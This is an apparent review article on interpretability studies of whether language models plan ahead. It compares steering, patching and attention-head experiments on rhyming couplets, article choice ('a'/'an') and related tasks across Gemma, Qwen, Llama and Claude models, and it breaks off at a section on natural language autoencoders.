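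To test this, the researchers took such features from each model's couplets and amplified them to three, five or seven times their usual activity. Meanwhile, the model continued fragments of 5 to 15 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A continuation counted as a success if it contained the word, was coherent up to that point and adapted the preceding words to fit it. A program checked for the word, Claude judged coherence, and the researchers judged adaptation by hand on a sample of 100 continuations per model that had passed the other checks.

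In one case, steering changed a story so that a girl "saw a cat in the night" instead of "saw a cat and started to follow it". Steering towards "dream" often gave "recurring dream" or "American dream". The "recurring dream" example is stronger evidence of preparation, because few nouns commonly follow "recurring", while almost any noun can follow "in the".

Larger models produced the chosen word more often and adapted the preceding words more often. Even in the 14B model, only about 10 per cent of continuations met all three conditions. Some steered models inserted the word where it made no sense. The experiment shows that a feature for a later word can sometimes cause the model to write a phrase that suits that word. It does not show how often the model uses such features without steering, and Hanna and Ameisen found them in only a small minority of couplets.

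### Why the verdicts differ

The two groups agree that changing the rhyme information at the end of the first line can change the rhyme of the second. They disagree mainly about whether the model chooses the earlier words of the second line to lead to that rhyme.

The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. Qwen3 models are weak at rhyming. In tests by Maar and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Gemma3 1B rhymed slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 models also rely on the last word of the first line more than some Gemma models do. Ma and Rui found the same dependence in Qwen3 models up to 32B and Llama3 models up to 70B, with both patching and steering, and only Gemma3 27B made real use of the line break. But the choice of models cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, and these scored above chance on the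 regeneration test.

The interventions also differ. Maar and colleagues used a mean-difference vector, which contains every average difference between two rhyme families at one layer, and picked the layer where it worked best. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the features that their rule detected. Any rhyme features it missed still carried the original sound, which may explain some of the steering failures. But feature edits are less likely to also introduce a subject that the rhyming words share, such as light and darkness.

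The choice of intervention can matter a great deal. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that six methods of redirecting rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, including mean-difference steering and activation patching, all failed. Mean-difference steering produced the target less than 0.5 per cent of the time in each of 20 rhyme groups, although the same procedure could change an answer from "Paris" to "Berlin". Editing transcoder features worked, but only at the last token before the rhyme. Jacopin first concluded that such features were necessary for seeing the model's plan. In a July 2026 revision, he limited this claim to the six methods he had tried, citing the results of Maar and colleagues.

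In his later stress test, Jacopin injected a word's feature at the line break and let small models write the whole next line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. A typical line, with "around" injected, was "Around the beach he soon found out," which still ends with the poem's own rhyme. Jacopin had chosen the features for their direct effect on the output, so they may have been unsuited to representing a word for later use.

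The same paper criticises the steering method of Maar and colleagues. Vector lengths ranged from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so a common multiplier of 1.5 moves the models' states by very different amounts. When Jacopin reran the method, rhyming fell from 60 to 30 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B but rose by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B at a multiplier of 1. The difference in length is a weak objection, because a multiplier of 1 always moves a model's state by the distance between its own two averages. A stronger objection is that he also found opposite effects in the two families after matching the size of the movement. However, he steered at a fixed layer about four-fifths of the way through each network, while Maar and colleagues chose the best layer each time and usually found it earlier in the network for the last word.

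Differences in the strictness of the tests probably explain most of the disagreement about backward planning. The regeneration test removes the first line, so the score can rise above chance even if the remaining words only slightly favour the rhyme. The context swap keeps the first line and the steering, and measures whether the new words help any further. A model could pass the first test and fail the second if its lines favour the rhyme but it relies mostly on the sound stored in the first line. Neither group ran the other's test, so it is unknown whether Gemma3 27B would pass the context swap, or whether Qwen-3's steered lines would pass the regeneration test under Hanna and Ameisen's edits.

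Nainani and colleagues reached a third conclusion, that the small model they tested improvised. They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B the carrot couplet from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final step, and no set of features met their criteria for planning. The line fits this reading, since "crunchy" suits a carrot but doesn't prepare for "habit". However, this is only one couplet, and the criteria were designed to detect a plan for a specific word, so they could miss a plan for a sound.

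### Plans for sounds and plans for words

Maar and colleagues mostly tested whether a model plans to end its line with a certain sound. The "rabbit" experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku tested for a more demanding kind of plan, to use a particular word. To see whether open models also plan particular words, Maar and colleagues tried to steer them between "light" and "night", which rhyme.

Maar and colleagues collected first lines that led a model to one of the two words at least 80 per cent of the time. Only a handful met this threshold, and they used these to compute a steering vector for the line break. They tested it on "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", with 500 samples per condition. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B, less than was possible when steering between rhyme families. They suggest that planning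 for specific words may emerge only in larger models. This conclusion is tentative because they tested only two models on one line and computed the vector from few examples.

### The effect of model size

Both groups found stronger signs of planning in larger models. In the study by Maar and colleagues, larger models rhymed more reliably and scored higher on most planning measures, as did instruction-tuned models compared with base versions. The point in the line at which steering first changed the model's predictions depended much less on size. Starting early also doesn't guarantee a better couplet, because some models wrote a suitable rhyming word before the line had reached a natural end.

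Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning improved earlier than backward planning as Qwen-3 models grew. The trend is less clear among the smallest models. Jacopin compared the 0.6B and 1.7B versions and found that editing features just before the rhyme had a stronger effect in the 0.6B model. In one comparison, the edits raised the probability of the injected word 157-fold in the 0.6B model and 16-fold in the 1.7B model. But even after the 157-fold increase, the word's probability was below 1 in 200,000. Edits so close to the rhyme test control over the next word more than planning, and differences in transcoder quality could also explain the result.

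Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn backward planning late because it is demanding and each task needs its own version. The usual training method, called teacher forcing, may also do little to encourage it. The model predicts each word of an existing text, then receives the correct word before predicting the next. If it fails to predict "golden" before "light", it still receives "golden" and can use it to predict "light". When a model instead learns by reinforcement from text it has written itself, a poor lead-up stays in the text and can spoil the ending. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect such training to put more pressure on models to plan, but their couplet experiments did not test this.

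## Where the rhyme is held and how later words read it

The couplet experiments trace the rhyme to the end of the first line, but they do not show which token supplies it, the last word or the line break after it.

A model that stores a target copies the rhyme's sound to the line break before the second line begins, and later tokens read that sound, or a word chosen to fit it, from the line break. A model that looks the rhyme up late doesn't use the state at the line break, but attends directly to the last word of the first line when the rhyme is due.

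The sound of the last word is available to the model in the word's input vector, before any layer has run. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a linear probe on the input vectors of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The probe identified the right speech sounds for about 96 per cent of single-token words, compared with 42 per cent when trained on random vectors. Rhyme information at the line break, by contrast, must come from computation in the model's layers.

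The same study contains a clear example of a late look-up. McLaughlin and colleagues asked the model for words that rhyme with a given word, so it had to produce a rhyme immediately and had nothing to plan. They patched each attention head and MLP, one at a time, between a prompt asking for rhymes with "clean" and one asking for rhymes with "track". Head 13 in layer 12 had the largest effect, 0.48 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. The next largest effect was 0.19. At the last token of the prompt, this head attends to the word to be rhymed, and its output favours tokens that sound like that word.

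Two other heads have nearly the same attention pattern. Removing all three stopped the model from producing a rhyme as a single token, and it wrote the rhyme in pieces instead, such as "l" followed by "ush". Keeping any one of the three was enough to preserve the normal behaviour. Because several heads can do the same job, a test that changes only one of them may show no effect.

### Probes at the line break

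Ma and Rui looked for a stored target in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6B to 70B parameters. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They then trained a probe for each layer and position to predict the final word from the model's state, and tested the probes on 200 held-out couplets.

The final word came on average eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text from The Pile, a large collection of documents, probes used to predict words eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses from word frequency. Probes at the line break of a couplet did far better, so the result does not reflect a general ability to read distant words from a model's state.

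To measure how concentrated the information was, Ma and Rui compared probe accuracy at the line break with accuracy at the first token of the second line. In Gemma3, accuracy was higher at the line break by 11 percentage points in the 1B model and by 38 points in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models up to 8B, the difference was indistinguishable from zero, but it was clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

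The drop after the line break suggests that these models do not pass the rhyme from one new token to the next. Later tokens probably retrieve it from the end of the first line when it is needed, but the probes cannot show whether it comes from the line break or from the last word.

### A shift around layer 30

Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts for activation patching. The prompts in each pair differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "filled with silent doom" and "filled with silent dread". The paired words are close in meaning, so a patch transfers a new sound with little change of topic. Both prompts in this pair continue with "when suddenly they". In one successful case, a patch from the "dread" prompt led the model to write "when suddenly they heard a creaking bed".

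For each model, the researchers replaced the state at one position in all layers at once and sampled 20 lines per pair. The table gives the share of lines that took the new rhyme.

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

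Patching the line break changed the rhyme in at most 7 per cent of lines in every model except Gemma3 27B. Even that figure may be due to chance, since it includes Qwen3 0.6B, where patching the last word worked only 1 per cent of the time. The larger Qwen3 and Llama-3 models therefore have rhyme information at the line break that they hardly use.

Differences in tokenization do not explain the contrast. Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat a comma and the following line break as one token, so a patch there covers both. Gemma3 uses a separate token for each, but patching the comma in Gemma3 27B had almost no effect.

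Ma and Rui then patched one layer at a time. In Gemma3 27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word worked well in the early layers and much less well from around layer 30 onward. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63 per cent of lines took the new rhyme. They call this shift a handoff.

The shift makes sense because a patch at one layer affects only what later layers read. Before any head has copied the rhyme to the line break, a patch at the last word affects everything that depends on that word. After the rhyme has been copied, patching the last word no longer changes the copy, so the line break becomes the more effective place to intervene. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B show no such shift. Patching the last word remains effective through their layers, as expected if tokens in the second line read that word directly.

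The 63 per cent figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 78, because it rests on five prompt pairs whose individual rates ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. It is also the highest figure from many layers, and picking the maximum tends to overstate an effect. The 67 per cent figure for all layers together does not have that problem, and steering with averaged vectors produced the same shift at the same depth, so the existence of the shift is much better established than its exact size.

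### Five heads that copy the rhyme

Only attention can bring the rhyme from the last word to the line break, so Ma and Rui searched for the heads responsible. Replacing the output of one head at a time in layers 27 to 45 had no measurable effect. They therefore ranked the heads by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word, and replaced several together. Three heads attend almost exclusively to that word, with weights of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95. The top five are heads 4 and 5 in layer 30 and heads 14, 15 and 29 in layer 28.

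The simpler of two procedures is ordinary activation patching, applied only to the output o(H) of each selected head H at the line break:

o_clean(H) ← o_corrupt(H)

Replacing the top one, two or three heads did almost nothing. With the top five replaced, 46 per cent of lines took the new rhyme, which is 73 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Replacing more heads, up to ten, did not increase the effect.

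The second procedure, path patching, is meant to isolate one route through the network, from the last word through the chosen heads to the line break and on to the output. It has two stages:

1. Run the clean prompt, but replace the state at the last word with the one from the corrupt prompt. Save what each chosen head now produces at the line break, o_mixed(H).
2. Run the clean prompt again with its last word unaltered, and insert only the saved outputs: o_clean(H) ← o_mixed(H).

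In the second stage, the state at the last word still contains the original rhyme, so if the new rhyme appears, it must have come through the chosen heads. With the same five heads, it appeared in 57 per cent of lines, which was 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole state. The rate stayed between 44 and 57 per cent with up to nine heads and fell to 32 per cent with fifteen. Randomly chosen heads and heads that attended to the comma had no effect, and neither did replacing MLP outputs at the line break.

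The controls are strong evidence that these heads carry the rhyme to the line break. The increase from 46 to 57 per cent is weaker evidence, because it could easily arise by chance with 100 lines from five pairs. The paired prompts differ only in the last word, so replacing that word's state in every layer would give the line break the same input as the corrupt prompt does, and the two procedures should then give the same result. Path patching would be more informative with prompts that differ in several places, where it could separate the last word's contribution from the rest.

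Despite their concentrated attention, the three heads have almost no effect by themselves, probably because the other heads still carry the original rhyme and the line changes only when the new sound outweighs the old one. The three interchangeable heads in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct show a similar redundancy.

Ma and Rui counted any word that rhymed with the corrupt prompt's last word as a success, so their result shows that Gemma3 27B stores at least a rhyme sound at the line break. The "rabbit" features suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku has already picked a word by that point, but Ma and Rui's result does not show this for Gemma3 27B.

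### Reading the rhyme in Gemma2 9B

A stored rhyme has no effect until later tokens read it. Maar and colleagues traced this step in the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B. They steered the model at the line break in layer 27 and examined places around the middle of the second line where its predictions changed most. Attention head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31 accounted for most of the change.

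As with the brick house couplet, the researchers removed the steering and restored only these two heads' outputs from the steered run. Across four couplets, this recovered between 59 and 93 per cent of the shift in logits. The lowest figure comes from a couplet that begins "He stubbed his toe, a striking pain". Without steering, "in vain" led "quite sick" by 3.37 logits. With the two heads patched, "quite sick" led by 1.47, and under full steering it led by 4.77.

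The highest figure comes from the couplet about a bird's wing. The two heads alone were enough to make "bathed" more likely than "where", so the model was using rhyme information there several words before the rhyme was due. But the evidence covers only four couplets, and the researchers looked specifically at places where steering had a large effect.

Maar and colleagues found that MLPs in layers 30 to 39 turn the information copied by the heads into specific predictions. Patching those MLPs recovered almost all of the effect of steering.

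Throughout the second line, both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the line break. They strongly influence the next word only at certain positions, usually towards the end of the line. Gemma2 9B therefore has access to both a stored rhyme and the original word at every step, and does not depend on one alone.

Maar and colleagues also found signs of storage in the sparse autoencoder feature for "-ight" rhymes that they used for steering. In 100 couplets with that rhyme, the feature was consistently active at the line break after the first line but not after the second, where no further rhyme was needed. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was no more active at the line break than on words with a different rhyme. This evidence is correlational, but it agrees with the steering results for the two models.

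To test whether Gemma3 27B also has two routes, Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. With both blocked, the model rhymed poorly. With only one blocked, it still rhymed well, and the words before the rhyme still led up to it, though not quite as well as with both available. The line break can contain the rhyme only if it has attended to the last word, so the block presumably applied only to the tokens of the second line.

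This result helps address a doubt that Ma and Rui raise about their own experiment, that the state at the line break might affect the rhyme only when researchers insert a foreign state. Maar and colleagues blocked the last word without inserting anything, and the model could still get the rhyme from its own state at the line break. The second route may also explain why patching the line break fails in about a third of lines, since the original word is still in the cache and the model can still read the old rhyme from it at later tokens.

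### Looking back in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen describe a late look-up in the larger Qwen-3 models. They built attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model, each explaining the rhyming word. One couplet by the 14B model reads "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The graphs suggest the following sequence:

1. The model begins the second line with little sign of planning.
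2. As the line nears its end, features for "near end of line" become active.
3. These features make attention heads look back to the end of the first line, where "end of line" features mark the place.
4. The heads copy the rhyme's sound, here "-ayed", into the second line, where it stays active until the model writes the rhyming word.
5. "End of line" features become active again, and the model finishes the line.

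The "near end of line" features affect the current token's attention query, and the "end of line" features affect the earlier token's key. Attribution graphs cannot show this because they hold attention fixed, so Hanna and Ameisen tested both groups of features in the original models.

The researchers first multiplied the "near end of line" features by five, starting from the third token of the second line. In all models above 0.6B, a rhyming word then appeared more than two tokens early. Some lines contained several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they reversed the features and multiplied them by five throughout the line, fewer than 20 per cent of lines rhymed, although every couplet in the sample had rhymed before the edit. The lines remained fluent, so the edit had not simply damaged the model.

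Reversing the "end of line" features in the first line also brought rhyming below 20 per cent. This fits their proposed role of marking the position that attention heads should attend to. The same features also affect when the model ends a line. Boosting them in the second line made the model end it early, and reversing them after the rhyme made the model continue the line.

These edits affect many features, so they could prevent a rhyme without affecting attention. For example, the model may not produce a rhyme if it no longer represents that the line is about to end. To test the attention step more directly, Hanna and Ameisen found the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they suppressed the "near end of line" features. They then redirected only that attention to the first token of the text, where attention usually has little effect. Rhyming fell far below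 100 per cent but remained 20 to 30 percentage points higher than after the feature edits. The five heads are therefore part of the mechanism, and other heads or features must account for the rest.

This mechanism explains why rhyme features at the end of the first line can control the rhyme in Qwen3, even though the model shows little preparation for it in the second line. If the model fetches the sound only near the end of the second line, the sound cannot influence the earlier words in that line. The mechanism also agrees with the patching results of Ma and Rui, who found that Qwen3 models depend on the last word at every size where patching had a clear effect.

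### Which models use the line break

The studies appear to disagree about which models use the line break, but most of the differences come from the choice of models.

| Study | Line break has a strong effect on the rhyme | Weak or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No other model tested |
| Maar and colleagues | Gemma2 9B, Gemma3 27B | Other Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models up to 32B |
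| Ma and Rui | Gemma3 27B | Gemma3 up to 12B, Qwen3 up to 32B, Llama-3 up to 70B |
| Jacopin | None | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B |

Ma and Rui report that, among the three model families they tested, only Gemma3 27B uses the line break. They did not test Gemma 2, so their report is compatible with the result for Gemma2 9B. Together, the studies identify three models that use the line break: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

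Jacopin's paper on prolepsis appears to add to the list only because it uses "planning site" for a different position. In the first version, from April 2026, he reported replicating the "planning site" of Claude 3.5 Haiku in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but his effective site was the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme. He makes this explicit in the July revision and adds that the line break has no causal effect on the rhyme in either model.

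Jacopin's later stress test includes a patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B that uses no features or steering vectors. He paired four-line poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third. He then copied the model's whole state at the following line break, in every layer, from one poem to the other and let the model write the fourth line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could explain. The model rhymed in only 28 per cent of lines without a patch, which limits how large the effect could have been, but the experiment could have detected a rate as low as 1.4 per cent.

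The exchanged states differed, so the line break contained some information about the preceding word. The patch had a small effect on the start of the new line, which opened with the other poem's rhyme word 33 times, compared with 4 times without the patch. As in the large Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the information was present but the model did not use it for the rhyme.

Size alone does not determine which models use the line break. Gemma 2 9B uses it, but the smaller Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 3 12B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training explains the difference. As Maar and colleagues point out, Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse Claude 3.5 Haiku's activity at the last word of the first line, so Claude may also read the rhyme directly from that word, as the two Gemma models can.

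## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires much less planning than writing a rhyme. "An" is correct only if the next word begins with a vowel sound, so a model that reliably writes "an" before "accountant" must have some information about that noun one token before writing it. Hanna and Ameisen count a word as planned only if it comes at least two tokens after the input. The noun comes exactly two tokens after, so this is the shortest plan their definition allows.

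The choice between "a" and "an" also makes backward planning easy to measure. Only "an" is correct before "accountant", whereas deciding whether "a powerful" prepares for "habit" in a couplet takes judgement.

### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models short descriptions with the final noun missing, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". They preceded each description with a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", because without one the models often continued with something other than an article.

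The 14B model continues the description of the accountant with "an". The attribution graph for this choice contains the following path:

1. At the final "is", the description activates features for accountants and accounting.
2. These activate features that raise the logit of "accountant" or of its beginning, such as "say 'acc'".
3. The "say" features for the noun activate "say 'a/an'" features.
4. The "say 'a/an'" features raise the logit of "an".

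The whole path runs up through the layers at one token position. Unlike a rhyme stored at a line break, the noun can therefore affect the article without any later token reading it from the cache.

"Say" features have a parallel in GPT-2 and Pythia models, where some neurons each raise the logit of one token. Earlier research had found such a neuron for "an". Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, found attention heads that activate these neurons only in certain contexts. One head, for example, activates the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". The Qwen-3 graph also has a representation of the later noun, which lies between the context and the article.

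### Results by model size

The test set contains 458 descriptions of professions and everyday objects. The correct article is "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105. Hanna and Ameisen measured recall for each article, which is how often the model predicted that article when it was correct. Every model's recall for "a" was above 80 per cent. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", so they failed on "an". The 4B and 8B models did better on "an", and the 14B model exceeded 80 per cent.

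When the researchers supplied the correct article, the smaller models often produced the intended noun. Most models did so in more than 60 per cent of cases, and those above 4 billion parameters did so in more than 80 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate how well the models could predict the noun beforehand, since the article rules out many nouns.

To see why models failed, Hanna and Ameisen counted planning features. They included a feature if it was active at the final "is" and either raised the logit of the noun (or its beginning) or had the noun in at least five of its ten most activating texts. When the correct article was "an", the two smallest models had few such features whether they chose correctly or not. The 4B and 8B models had many when they chose correctly and far fewer when they didn't. The 14B model had many in both cases. The 4B and 8B models therefore seem to fail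 partly because they don't activate the noun strongly enough before choosing the article.

### Removing and amplifying the noun

Zeroing a model's planning features lowered the probability of "an" in cases where the model had correctly chosen it. When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying these features by five sharply raised the probability of "an", even in the 4B and 8B models. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help.

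Neither edit had much effect when the correct article was "a". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to "a" being far more common in English, so a model can write it by default and needs information about the noun mainly when the correct article is "an".

A toy calculation shows how large the asymmetry can be. Suppose "a" starts with a logit of 2 and "an" with 0, and the noun's features add 3 to the correct article. Before "accountant", the logits are 2 for "a" and 3 for "an", so "an" has a probability of 0.73. Zeroing the features lowers it to 0.12. Before "teacher", the logits are 5 and 0, so "a" has a probability of 0.99. Zeroing the features lowers it only to 0.88. Removing the same contribution of 3 changes which article is more likely only before "accountant".

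In the real models, the contributions are probably unequal as well. For each attribution graph, Hanna and Ameisen measured the share of the total influence on the output that passed through the planning features. In cases that needed "an", this share was larger when the model chose correctly, while in cases that needed "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

### Blocking the indirect route

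These results may have a less interesting explanation. The vector that the "accountant" features add to the residual stream might happen to resemble the output vector for "an", in which case the features would raise the logit of "an" directly. Together with a general mechanism that favours both articles after "is", this would produce the right choice without any step that works out which article the noun needs.

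To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while holding the model's other features at their original values. Editing the "accountant" features could then still affect the output directly, but could no longer change the "say 'a/an'" features. If the edits' whole effect had been direct, holding the other features fixed would have made no difference.

The effects became much weaker. Zeroing the planning features did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. So most of the benefit passes through intermediate features, as the graph suggests. The control does not show whether those features apply a general rule about vowel sounds or a memorised link between "accountant" and "an".

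In another test, the researchers amplified planning features from the article task while the models continued fragments of children's stories. The models often produced the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This also suggests that the noun's features do not make an article more likely by themselves. However, some of these sentences may have needed "the" or no article.

### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

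Hanna and Ameisen built a similar task using subtraction. In a typical prompt, there were 2 cats and 1 went away, and the text ends with "Now, there". The model should continue with "is" if one animal is left and with "are" otherwise. Since the verb comes before the number, the model has to use the result of the subtraction before writing it.

| Task | Test cases | Recall of the harder form | Effect of editing planning features |
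|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | 458 | "an": above 80% at 14B | Strong for "an", almost none for "a" |
| "is" or "are" | 360 | "is": perfect from 8B upwards | Strong for "is", almost none for "are" |
| "el" or "la" | 411 | "la": never above 60% | Little effect |

The 0.6B and 1.7B models failed to produce "is" because they did not use the result of the subtraction to choose the verb, although they could subtract. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, small models still gave the right number nearly every time, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

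Freezing the other features again weakened the effect of the edits, though less than in the article task. The comparison between "is" and "are" is uneven because the researchers found more planning features for 1 than for larger numbers. They could not tell whether the models represent larger numbers differently or the transcoders had missed some features.

In the Spanish task, the model reads a description such as "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) and has to choose "el" before "pulpo" (octopus). Editing planning features made little difference, mainly because few were active. Those that the researchers found tended to respond to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is not proficient enough in Spanish, so the result is weak evidence about whether models that are better at Spanish plan.

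Qwen-3 is much stronger in Chinese, where a number and a noun usually have a measure word between them that depends on the noun, somewhat like "head" in "four head of cattle". The researchers wrote ten sentences that called for different measure words. They then suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and injected those for another's. Larger models generally switched to the expected measure word more often, with the rate rising from 20 to 52 per cent. Freezing other features cut the effect by about half. Direct effects may matter more here because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. The sample is very small, but it extends the result beyond English grammar.

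### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested article choice in the same 23 models they used for rhyming. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote 13 questions per noun to compute steering vectors. They then steered the models on new questions, some suggesting one of the nouns and others neutral, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" Each prompt included two answered examples to show the models that they should answer with an article and a noun.

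In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that begins with a vowel made "an" more common and "a" less common, and steering towards a noun that begins with a consonant did the reverse. Steering also made the target noun more frequent, but on suggestive questions the noun remained much rarer than in answers to questions meant to elicit it. Maar and colleagues suggest that information about the answer is spread over several positions and layers, so steering at just one captures only part of it.

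As with rhymes, the researchers steered each model at the position where steering worked best, usually the last word of the question. The question mark worked best for the Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions, and for one Qwen model on suggestive ones. Success at the question mark is better evidence of planning, because steering at the last word might only change how the model interprets the question. The researchers counted articles and nouns separately, so their figures do not show how often a steered article matched the noun after it.

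The mechanism differs from the one for rhymes. The two attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contributed little to answering questions, while a head in a later layer was particularly important.

Maar and colleagues also steered Gemma3 27B at the question mark in a subtraction task. In one question, there were 7 keys but 4 were lost, and the answer begins "Now there". Without steering, the model almost always continued with "are 3". When they steered it towards an answer of 1, it wrote "is" in 93 per cent of samples and "1" in 58 per cent.

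The model might have chosen "1" merely because it had just written "is". To test this, the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering the model. It never answered "1", so the steering must have affected the number separately from the verb. This control would be less informative for the larger Qwen-3 models, which tend to write "1" after an incorrect "is".

Steering worked unusually well on the keys question. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering changed the verb in 9.4 per cent of samples and the number in 9.0 per cent. When the answer was 1, steering towards 3 changed the verb in 52.8 per cent of samples but never produced "3". In these cases, the vector seems to have encoded singular versus plural more than a particular number.

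### Is "an accountant" one stored unit?

A sceptic could accept all the article results and still deny that they involve planning. The model may have learned "an accountant" as a single expression that takes several tokens to write. Writing "an" would then be the first step of writing that expression, just as writing "hab" is the first step of writing "habit".

Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the model has to work out the number and choose a verb to match. Their reply is persuasive about the subtraction but less so about the verb, because only one of the possible answers takes "is", and a model could succeed by storing the phrase "there is 1".

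Some of their other results are harder to explain if the models store the article and noun as a unit. When they supplied the wrong article, the best models still produced the intended noun in 30 to 40 per cent of cases. If the noun were available only as part of "an accountant", it should rarely follow "a". The story experiment, in which amplifying a noun's features seldom produced an article, also suggests that the models represent the noun separately from its article.

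More direct evidence comes from invented words. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied three models with 1B to 3B parameters. They first found a direction in the models' word vectors that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from words beginning with a consonant sound. Although they fitted this direction only to words whose spelling matches their sound, it correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university".

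Next, they created 500 artificial word vectors, put each into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …" and asked for an English translation. Changing only the vector's position along the sound direction switched the models' usual choice from "a" to "an". Because the words were invented, the models could not have stored them in combination with an article. However, each word was already in the prompt, so the models did not have to work out which noun was coming.

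Kim and Lee therefore also examined ordinary text from Wikipedia. A trained linear map could predict the noun or adjective following an article from the model's state just before the article. The correct word was among the map's top five predictions in about 90 per cent of cases. Moving that state along the corresponding sound direction reversed 84 to 90 per cent of article choices at the most effective layer. The figure was 86 per cent in Llama-3.3-70B.

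The two results are compatible, even though the three models with 1B to 3B parameters are much smaller than the 14B Qwen-3 model that reliably chose "an". Kim and Lee kept only passages in which the model already predicted both the article and the next word correctly, so their figures do not measure how often small models succeed in general. Their edits also worked mainly in the last layers, and they did not freeze other features as Hanna and Ameisen did, so part of the effect could come from the edits directly making one article more likely. The invented words are stronger evidence against stored units, because the researchers changed only the word's sound in the input and let the model choose the article.

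## Changing a rhyme by editing a written description of the model's state

Researchers in the couplet experiments changed planned rhymes by editing features, copying states from a second prompt or averaging over many first lines. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead edited an English description of the model's state. One network described the state of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break of the carrot couplet. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", and a second network converted the edited text into a change to the model's state. Opus 4.6 then often ended the next line with "mouse".

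The description also contained plainly false statements about the prompt. The experiment therefore tests how much can be learned from an intervention based on an unreliable description.

### From an internal state to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer turns a state into text. It is given a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with one word's vector replaced by h, the state from one layer and position. The activation reconstructor turns the description z back into a state, without access to h or the original text. It keeps only the model's layers up to the one h came from, followed by a learned linear map.

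Training minimises the average squared distance between the original state and the reconstruction:

L = E ‖ h − AR(z) ‖², where z is a description that the verbalizer samples for h

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

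FVE = 1 − L / E ‖ h − h̄ ‖²

Here h̄ is the average state. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always equals h̄ scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, and the one for Opus 4.6 scored lowest.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer produced nonsense. So they first trained both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence helped keep the verbalizer's text readable.

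The warm start also affects what the descriptions contain. Opus 4.5 was instructed to give the features most useful for predicting the next words, with a final item about the last token. A verbalizer trained on such examples will tend to predict how a text continues, whether or not the model's state contains a plan.

### Turning "rabbit" into "mouse"

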